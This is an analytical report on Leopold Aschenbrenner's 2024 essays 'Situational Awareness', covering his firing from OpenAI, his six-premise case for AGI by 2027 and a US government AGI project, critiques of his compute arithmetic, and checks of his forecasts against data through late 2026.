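# Forecasts by AI lab insiders in 2024 of a national-security race to AGI

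## The essay, its author and the terms it uses

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published a series of essays titled *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of a handful of frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Aschenbrenner predicted that these companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, by about 2027. He also predicted that far more capable systems would follow by the end of the decade, and that the United States and China would come to see the race to build them as a matter of national survival. He expected the US government to respond with something like the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

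Little of this was new to people inside the labs. One AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had packaged well what was "already common wisdom" there. Other former lab staff forecast similar dates but gave quite different advice. Aschenbrenner, however, combined these ideas into a single argument, running from computing trends to a government takeover, in an essay that investors and national security officials passed around.

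### Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, the son of two doctors. He entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, having majored in mathematics, statistics and economics. At 17 he wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects) that impressed the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a four-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released with the essays, he said that in some sense he was still doing economics, looking at straight lines on a graph and thinking about feedback loops. That description also fits his method in the essays.

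He did some economics research at Oxford and elsewhere, then joined the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund's team of four planned to give away billions of dollars. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 and turned out to be a fraud. According to Fortune, there is no evidence that anyone at the charity knew the money was stolen.

In 2023 Aschenbrenner moved to OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The standard technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Aschenbrenner told Patel that once a model produces a million lines of complex code, no rater can tell whether the code is any good. The team's job was to find a successor to this technique.

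OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, and reported that OpenAI had also fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The headline refers to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous autumn. Aschenbrenner later dedicated his essays to Sutskever.

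Accounts of what happened differ. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shown to three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time, and that he had first checked the document and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed the company to say which part was confidential, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this absurd because the Superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon.

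He believes the real cause of his firing was a different document, an internal memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that human resources formally warned him after he took those concerns to the board. Fortune reports OpenAI's reply that the security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disputes many of his claims about its security and his departure. The two sides agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and why the company acted. There is little public evidence on either point beyond each side's account. Within weeks the heads of the Superalignment team had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

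### What he published

The essays appeared on 4 June 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024). Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put their length at 50,000 words over 165 pages and warned readers that the author, who had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, was not disinterested.

AI researchers usually use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as knowing that it is being tested. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) applies the term to people. By his estimate only a few hundred people understand what is coming, mainly lab staff and others in San Francisco, and he counts himself among them.

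After a short introduction, Part I forecasts AGI and Part II the jump from there to superintelligence. Part III has four chapters on what Aschenbrenner calls the challenges: building enormous computing clusters, securing the labs against spies, controlling superhuman systems, and beating China. Part IV predicts the government project and Part V offers closing thoughts. The two technical forecasts take up 67 pages of the PDF, but the geopolitical claims, which matter most for policy, get only 15 pages on why the free world must win and another 15 on the government project.

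He says that he drew only on public information, his own thinking, what people in the field generally know, and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. The mix varies a good deal by topic. His figures for past growth in computing power come from public estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His confidence about the next few years is based partly on San Francisco rumours of huge chip orders, which outsiders could not check at the time.

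In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the closing part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner sets out a position he calls "AGI realism", which he places between two camps. The "doomers" expect AI to destroy humanity. He credits them with seeing AGI coming early, but finds their thinking rigid and their calls for an indefinite pause unworkable. The "e/accs" (effective accelerationists) want AI to advance as fast as possible. He agrees that progress must continue, but accuses them of not believing in AGI at all, because they expect only better chatbots and so see nothing to fear. The three tenets of AGI realism are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up", because the dangers are real but manageable.

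Aschenbrenner's position is less of a midpoint between the doomers and the accelerationists than it looks. He is fairly near the doomers on how dangerous the technology is, but much closer to the accelerationists on what to do over the next few years, since he rules out a pause and wants a rapid expansion of American power generation to supply the clusters. He also writes that the smartest people in the field have converged on his view, but the only evidence he offers is that he knows them.

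### The vocabulary

In "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", the first part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses AGI to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He chose that job because a machine that can do AI research can help to build its successor, and he allows that robotics, medicine and law might take longer. In the same chapter, however, he writes that AGI will automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. That definition is much more demanding, so a forecast of AGI in 2027 might be right by the first definition and wrong by the second. This report uses the first. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at almost all cognitive work.

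He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. The scale is logarithmic, so gains that multiply one another can be added up. He counts effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A lab that trains a model on ten times as many chips gains one OOM. If it also finds a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, it gains another, and its effective compute has grown a hundredfold.

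Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that release abilities a model already has. Letting a model reason step by step is like giving a scratchpad to a person who had to answer hard mathematics problems with the first thing that came to mind. The score rises even though the person is no cleverer. Giving a model a web browser or the means to run code has a similar effect. Aschenbrenner cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a model to act on its own. The same underlying GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% with the additional training it had on release, and nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. These gains are large but hard to convert into OOMs, which weakens any forecast that depends on them.

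Two further terms concern what a spy might steal. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab train better models with the same computing power. A thief with the secrets still needs chips, electricity and competent engineers, but the secrets are very easy to pass on. *Situational Awareness* estimates in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that someone could convey the essential recipe in a one-hour call.

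### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner does not number his claims, but the case reduces to six, each of which leans on some of those before it.

1. AGI will arrive by about 2027. Effective compute grew by some five OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, a period in which models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a bright high-school student. Another jump of that size by the end of 2027, together with unhobbling, should produce something that can do an AI researcher's job.

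2. Superintelligence will follow soon after. Labs could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI and set them to work on AI research, squeezing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that AI systems themselves bring about.

3. A lead in superintelligence decides wars. A country one to three years ahead, or conceivably only months, would hold a decisive advantage: enough to defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, without serious loss.

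4. China can compete. It trails in 2024, but it builds power stations far faster than the United States does, can make adequate chips, and could steal the weights and algorithmic secrets that American labs guard so poorly.

5. Only a healthy lead allows safety. By this Aschenbrenner means a margin over rivals large enough to permit a slowdown, say two years, of which the leader might spend six months checking that its systems are under control. With a margin of two months, neither side would dare to stop.

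6. The state will therefore take over. By 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running an AGI effort that he calls The Project. The leading labs will merge into it more or less voluntarily, in a relationship that might resemble the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The last of these premises is odd because the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, *IV. The Project*, presents it as a prediction, whether or not anyone likes the outcome. It also does not depend on the earlier claims being true. If officials in Washington come to believe that a lead decides wars and that China is close behind, they may act on that belief even if it is mistaken. The fifth premise, by contrast, is advice, and it fails if a race uses up the margin the leader hoped to devote to safety.

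Aschenbrenner acknowledges more uncertainty than his prose style suggests. He writes that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong, and that he is describing the most likely scenario among a wide range. That scenario could still be improbable, even if each step in it seems reasonable. If each of six steps had an 80% chance of holding, and the steps were independent, all six would hold about 26% of the time. The steps are not really independent (an intelligence explosion would make a decisive lead much more plausible, for example), so the true figure could be higher.

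### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Aschenbrenner takes the name for his prediction, and most of its storyline, from the history of the atomic bomb. As he tells it, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible long before most of his colleagues did, and begged them to keep their results secret. They mocked or ignored him. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did very little. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments would lead to the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 in 2024 money), and Szilard reckoned that official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in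 December.

General Leslie Groves went on to run the project for the Army, while the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the weapons at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert. (Aschenbrenner ends his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends.") *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, repeats Aschenbrenner's figure for the project's peak spending, 0.4% of American economic output, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. The B-29 bomber cost more. The project was so secret that neither Congress at large nor Harry Truman, as vice president, knew about it. Aschenbrenner would not copy that secrecy, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any AI equivalent.

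He concludes from this that governments hesitate over a new weapon until enough scientists agree that it is coming, and then act all at once. He saw the same pattern in the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks before Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. This reading is convenient for a forecaster because government inaction in 2024 or 2025 counts as evidence of the early phase rather than evidence against the forecast. But he also gave dates, so the forecast can still be proved wrong.

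The precedent fits less well on the role of private companies. Fermi had to wait for government money, whereas the AI labs were already raising billions from private investors. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this in a footnote. He writes that American companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so a project that kept the labs as partners would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

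## The forecast of AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon after

The first two of Aschenbrenner's six premises concern the technology, and they are the ones he supports with arithmetic. He forecasts AGI by about 2027 by adding up trend lines, and superintelligence soon after by estimating how much faster AI research would go if machines did it. The trend lines have held up fairly well, but the argument is weaker where he infers intelligence from computing power and the speed of research from the number of researchers.

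### Counting the OOMs

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts from Epoch AI's estimates of the compute OpenAI used to train three models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 2019, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ by 2023. He estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

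Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because the leading labs no longer publish their methods. In image recognition, where the record is public, the computing power needed for a given performance fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Prices also suggest progress, since GPT-4 cost customers about as much at release as GPT-3 had, although it was a far better model. From such evidence, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms contributed 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

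He then extends both trends to the end of 2027.

| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four more years at trend | Aschenbrenner's range to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The last row contains a discrepancy. Half an OOM a year from each source makes one OOM a year, so four years give 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, but Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5, a factor of 100,000. The missing OOM could come from a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which would add 3 OOMs of computing power, but he calls that only plausible, whereas he thinks 2 very likely. It could also come from counting from 2022, when OpenAI says it finished the main training run for GPT-4, because five years at one OOM a year give 5. Either explanation is defensible, but the difference between 4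 and 5 OOMs matters because he forecasts a repeat of the earlier jump, and 4 would fall short of even the low estimate for that jump.

The earlier jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, was also unusual. Computing power rose by 2 OOMs in a single year because OpenAI went from running a small experiment to filling a whole data centre. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this and accepts that the scale-up cannot last. Spending on one training cluster can climb from a million dollars to perhaps a trillion, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chips, too, can be specialised for AI only once. He concludes that forecasters should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI needs, not how many years. He expects the world to pass through about ten OOMs this decade and far fewer in the next, so AGI probably comes soon or else takes a long time. This is a good argument that the 2020s are special, but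 it does not show that AGI needs five OOMs.

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of the sum, although he thinks it matters about as much as the other two. Its largest component is what he calls the test-time compute overhang. Models produce text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently on one problem, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, while millions would be equivalent to months. To convert thinking time into training, he uses a 2021 result by Andy Jones on the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more computation during play made up for about 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs more thinking would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs more training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

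### Preschoolers and high-schoolers

None of this establishes how clever the resulting model will be. Researchers have measured regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computing power a lab uses for training and how well the model predicts text, and OpenAI found that performance on coding problems improved smoothly over six orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren doesn't come from scaling laws. He calls GPT-2 a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences and had trouble counting to five. He calls GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler because it beat most high-schoolers in exams. He admits that the analogy is "highly imperfect".

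A preschooler is about 4 years old and a school-leaver about 17, so on these labels about five OOMs corresponded to 13 years of development. At that rate, another five should produce the equivalent of a 30-year-old, roughly the age of a scientist a few years past a doctorate. Aschenbrenner reasons in the same way when he remarks that AI is growing up at about three times the speed of a child. But he placed the three points on the line by eye, using mostly the kinds of test on which language models do best. Kannegieter objected that competent high-schoolers can learn to drive, can do arithmetic with long numbers, and can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, tests that would put GPT-4 at elementary-school level or below.

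The forecast could be made without the labels, because one can observe whether a model can do an AI researcher's job, which is Aschenbrenner's working test for AGI. But the labels are the reason for expecting AGI in 2027 rather than 2032. Without them, the argument is that models improved enormously over one run of OOMs, and that another such run may well bring them to the level of an expert.

### A hundred million researchers

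In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers the labs could run. By 2027 he expects them to have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. In 2024 a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, and he assumes that better models will cost about the same per token. Thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million people.

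The estimate is rough. If a model needs ten tokens where a person needs one, the workforce shrinks to 10 million. Aschenbrenner writes that the exact numbers hardly matter, and he is right about this, because a leading lab in 2024 employed only a few hundred people on this work. He adds that a lab could run fewer copies at higher speed. Jacob Steinhardt calculated that it could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed instead of 100 million at five times.

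Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a decade of progress comes to 5 OOMs. Achieving that in one year requires a tenfold acceleration from roughly a million times as much research effort. Since 10 is the sixth root of a million, the pace of progress need only rise with the sixth root of effort. He calls the assumption conservative, and it sounds conservative when stated this way.

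### The bottlenecks

The objection he takes most seriously is that the new researchers would have to share the existing chips. Testing ideas in machine learning takes computing power, so a hundred million researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whether Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration is easy or impossible depends on how readily research labour can replace computing power, which is very hard to measure in advance. A standard formula from economics gives research output as Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times K, however much labour a lab adds. With σ at 0.5, an infinite number of researchers would only double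 the pace of research. At 0.77 they could raise it about tenfold, and at 0.9 more than five-hundredfold.

His answers amount to saying that K is not really fixed. Researchers can test many ideas at small scale. The original Transformer, for example, the design behind all these models, was trained on eight chips in a few days. By 2027, GPT-4 would count as small scale, and a lab could retrain it 100,000 times in a year. Lab colleagues told him that getting experiments right the first time would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Each gain in efficiency also frees computing power for more experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers who considered a smaller case, in which 30 copies working at 30 times human speed replace each employee, a 900-fold increase in labour. They thought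 experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that the extra thinking could get considerably more out of each one.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress that matters for the leading models. If extra researchers were so valuable, the academics should contribute more, and Bradbury thinks they don't because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that far fewer of them are good enough to work at the labs, that until recently most did not study language models at all, and that they do not know the labs' unpublished methods. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have much more computing power than OpenAI without being far ahead. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that Bradbury's evidence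 is ambiguous, not that chips matter little.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary AI company, which has 4,000 researchers, 10 million chips and a year to work, with a slow one that has 800 weaker researchers, 500 million chips and a week. Both have about the same total chip-hours, yet the slow company would surely achieve much less. By the same reasoning, a company with 200,000 excellent researchers, 200,000 chips and 50 years should achieve much more than the ordinary one. The first conclusion is persuasive, but the second does not follow from it, because a large cut in labour could affect output much more than a large increase. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a fiftieth reduces output about 25-fold, while multiplying labour by fifty does not quite double it.

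Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, so automated researchers might only keep progress at its present rate or produce a burst that soon fizzles out. Aschenbrenner, who once worked on economic models of this kind, answers with a rough calculation. Algorithmic efficiency improved about 100-fold in four years, while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold gain lets a lab run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next such gain needs only ten times as many, progress can sustain itself. But computing power also grew about 100-fold over those four years. If some of the progress came from running more experiments rather than adding people, the return on people alone is lower than he calculates, possibly too low for progress to sustain itself. His fallback argument, that a million-fold increase in effort would produce a very large one-off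 gain even if progress then fizzled out, seems more secure.

Partial automation would help much less. If people still had to do 30% of the work, the work as a whole could go at most 3.3 times as fast, even if machines did the other 70% instantly. Aschenbrenner accepts this and offers a slower schedule that allows for it. In 2026/27, an automated engineer with blind spots would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027/28, systems that can do over 90% of a researcher's job would raise that to three times or more. In 2028/29, progress would reach ten times its old pace and lead to superintelligence. This schedule is more useful than the headline dates because readers can check each stage when its date arrives.

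The data wall threatens the first premise as well as the second. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public crawl of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but after about 16 repetitions the gain is nearly zero. Aschenbrenner wrote that the method would plateau without something new, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out". He took hope from AlphaGo, the program that learned Go by imitating experts and then became superhuman by playing itself millions of times. He thought language models needed an equivalent of this self-play, and he guessed that the labs would find one.

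### Kannegieter's four leaps of faith

In an August 2024 critique in Lawfare, Kannegieter treated this guess as typical of the whole argument. He identified four leaps of faith: the comparison with high-schoolers, and the assumptions that models can reason, that data will not run short, and that researchers will stop models from making things up (hallucination).

He stated categorically that large language models could not reason. He argued that they matched patterns in their training data and failed on problems outside it. He cited GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic, which never exceeded 10% once numbers reached five digits. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that use no language, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to produce "B is A".

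Later results have undercut this part of the critique. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took an existing language model and rewarded it for reaching correct answers, with no further training on text. The model's score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. This closely matched Aschenbrenner's suggestion that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach models to plan and correct their own errors. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, GPT-5 later won gold at the Maths Olympiad, whose problems are new each year, so a model cannot simply have memorised them.

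The same method answered part of the objection about data, because a model that learns by attempting problems needs less text. Kannegieter had cited analysts whose median date for exhausting good public text was 2028, and pointed out that much expertise is never written down. But he also noticed that the talk Aschenbrenner had cited on AlphaGo contained a warning that most tasks lack a clear criterion of success. Go games, proofs and programs with tests all have one, but a research agenda does not. This was Kannegieter's best point, because it suggests that progress would be fast on tasks with clear criteria and might lag on the rest.

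Hallucination is harder to score. Kannegieter argued that a research assistant is useless if it fabricates even occasionally and then builds on its fabrications, and he fairly complained that the word "hallucination" appears once in 165 pages. Engineers can partly protect themselves by running code to see whether it works, but nobody can check a scientific judgement that quickly.

He also made a point about policy that holds whether or not his technical claims do. In a survey he cited, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do the researchers' own job by 2060. He wrote that even if AGI came only ten years later than Aschenbrenner expected, governments could drop the measures that make sense only in a three-year emergency and spend the decade on safety and diplomacy.

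### The first year of data

By June 2025, a year after the forecast, there was enough public information to check its trend lines. Growth in training compute of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from GPT-4 implied a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the spring of 2025. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was about 0.4 OOM above the line for its date. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was between 0.2 and 0.5 OOM below, a speculative estimate put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about 0.24 below, and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was about 0.76 below.

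The published evidence on algorithms is patchy. Better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), designs that use only part of a model at a time, and more careful choice of data have together produced a 3.5- to 10-fold gain since GPT-4. Over the 27 months after GPT-4's release, that is 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, somewhat below the trend. The labs' secret methods may well have made up the difference, but many optimisers that seem to offer large efficiency gains are never used in a large training run.

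The industrial forecasts were more accurate for total spending, chip production and electricity use than for the size of individual clusters. Aschenbrenner's doubling of investment each year implied about $300 billion for 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to spend about $320 billion, though not all of it on AI. Manufacturers looked set to ship 12 to 16 million AI chips that year, against a forecast of 15 to 20 million. AI's share of American electricity was between 2.3% and 2.9%, against a forecast of 3%, but only counting power that companies had contracted for but not yet switched on. The largest clusters confirmed to have been used for a single training run had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while the trend implied 300,000. Companies were buying the chips, but they had trouble wiring, cooling and powering so many in one place.

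A year is a short time in which to test the forecast, and most of these figures measure inputs. They show that the industry was spending roughly what Aschenbrenner said it would and that effective compute was growing at close to the rate he predicted. They provide very little evidence about whether continuing these trends would produce AGI.

### Claims due by December 2026

The growth in training compute seems to have stayed on trend. A rough estimate based on Anthropic's supply of chips is that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, took around 10²⁷ operations to train. That is 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than GPT-4, released 3.1 years earlier, or 0.54 OOMs a year.

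Aschenbrenner wrote that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025/26. On questions with known answers, they did so comfortably. When he was writing, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists score about 80%, and he expected models to beat the test within a generation or two. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-5 answers such questions better than doctoral students in the field. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Stephen Witt lists several of the essay's predictions, among them that AI would outperform PhDs at intellectual tasks and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027. Witt concludes that "all this has occurred". His list is fair, but it omits the most important claim, that a model will be able to do an AI researcher's job, and the deadline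 for that is another year away.

The revenue forecast was nearly right. Aschenbrenner calculated that if revenue kept doubling every six months, as OpenAI's had been, a company would reach $10 billion a year by early 2025 and $100 billion by the middle of 2026. Microsoft put its AI business at $13 billion in January 2025, and OpenAI reached $10 billion that June. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, so it fell behind the forecast in 2024 and later caught up. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), Anthropic went from $1 billion a year in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, so it missed the target date on its own. Anthropic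 and OpenAI together had almost certainly passed $100 billion by October, because OpenAI needed to contribute only $19 billion, less than twice what it was earning 16 months earlier.

The forecast that agents will take over software work by 2027/28 cannot be judged yet, but the schedule's predicted speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 can. The best evidence comes from METR, which had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or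 as high as 3.

The estimate depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR suggested two possible reasons for the drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

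METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and thought other factors had also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If that guess is right, the headline figure implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, which is within Aschenbrenner's range for 2026/27. The 1.4 figure implies only 1.3 times, which is below that range.

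Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Still, METR took no payment for the work and was free to say that redactions had affected its findings. Its central estimate is the nearest thing to an independent test of Aschenbrenner's schedule, and it supports the schedule, though not strongly enough to convince a sceptic.

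### Three years of progress in one

On 24 November 2026 Aschenbrenner sent a 167-page letter to the investors in his hedge fund, which had just lost 65% in a quarter. In it he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). The fullest account of his reasoning is *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), by a journalist at Tencent. Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring between two and six years' worth of progress at the pace of 2024, with a median of about three. 80,000 Hours estimates that three years of progress is more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

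The letter uses the same arithmetic as in 2024. 凤凰网 reports that Aschenbrenner still has effective compute growing about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about threefold, or half an OOM. He now thinks AI has raised the pace of algorithmic progress to two or three times its old rate. If hardware keeps its old pace, overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast, the figures 晓静 gives. By the same calculation, for 2027 to bring two years of progress at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve at three times their old rate throughout the year. Three years of progress would require five times the old rate, and six years would require eleven. His low case, two years, therefore requires little beyond what he believes is already happening, since three times is the top of his estimate for the present. His median, three years, requires algorithmic progress to speed up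 again by about as much as it already has.

The letter's forecast differs little from the slower of his two 2024 schedules, though both Chinese accounts present it as bolder than his earlier ones. That schedule had progress running at three times its old pace in 2027/28 and superintelligence following in 2028/29. He now treats the slower schedule as the likely one, brings its end forward slightly, and has some data.

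Most of the data come from the labs. Anthropic's agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each of its engineers delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. OpenAI's agents put in about eight working days for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These figures measure how much the labs use AI, but not how much they gain from it. The letter relies on METR for the gain, and 晓静's account includes the 1.9 and 80% figures but omits the lower figure that METR found across all developers.

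Aschenbrenner also forecasts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November, and that automated researchers will surpass human ones by the end of the year. He admits that he assumed the curve behind the Claude dates rather than fitting it to data. In October 2026, eight months before the June date, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

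The letter also contains evidence against a rapid acceleration. Aschenbrenner concedes that researchers with AI can write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce and some of the work still needs human judgement. He considered this bottleneck the most important one in 2024. His figures loosely resemble the pessimistic case, in which fifty times the labour yields about twice the output, though code is only part of research labour and a well-chosen experiment is worth several careless ones. He expects the shortage to slow the acceleration without stopping it, and his median forecast for 2027 depends on that expectation being correct.

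## Whether a lead in superintelligence would decide wars

Even if AGI and superintelligence arrive on Aschenbrenner's schedule, the first country to have them may not be able to defeat the others. Wars depend on factories, trained people and the enemy's mistakes as well as on inventions. Aschenbrenner's third premise must also be that the lead would be decisive, because a modest military advantage, though worth having, would hardly justify reorganising the American state to get it.

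### From automated scientists to dominance

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade if they worked on weapons. He compares this to an army going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. He argues that a gap of 20 to 30 years in military technology is enough to win a war outright, as the American-led coalition did against Iraq in 1991. He therefore claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or of months if the intelligence explosion is fast, could be decisive even against a nuclear power.

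The figures are consistent only for the longer leads. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per calendar year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years opens a gap of 20 to 30 years, a one-year lead opens a gap of ten years, and a three-month lead opens a gap of two and a half. Aschenbrenner says "less than a decade", so the rate could be higher, but a three-month lead would open a 20-year gap only if the leader made 80 years of progress a year.

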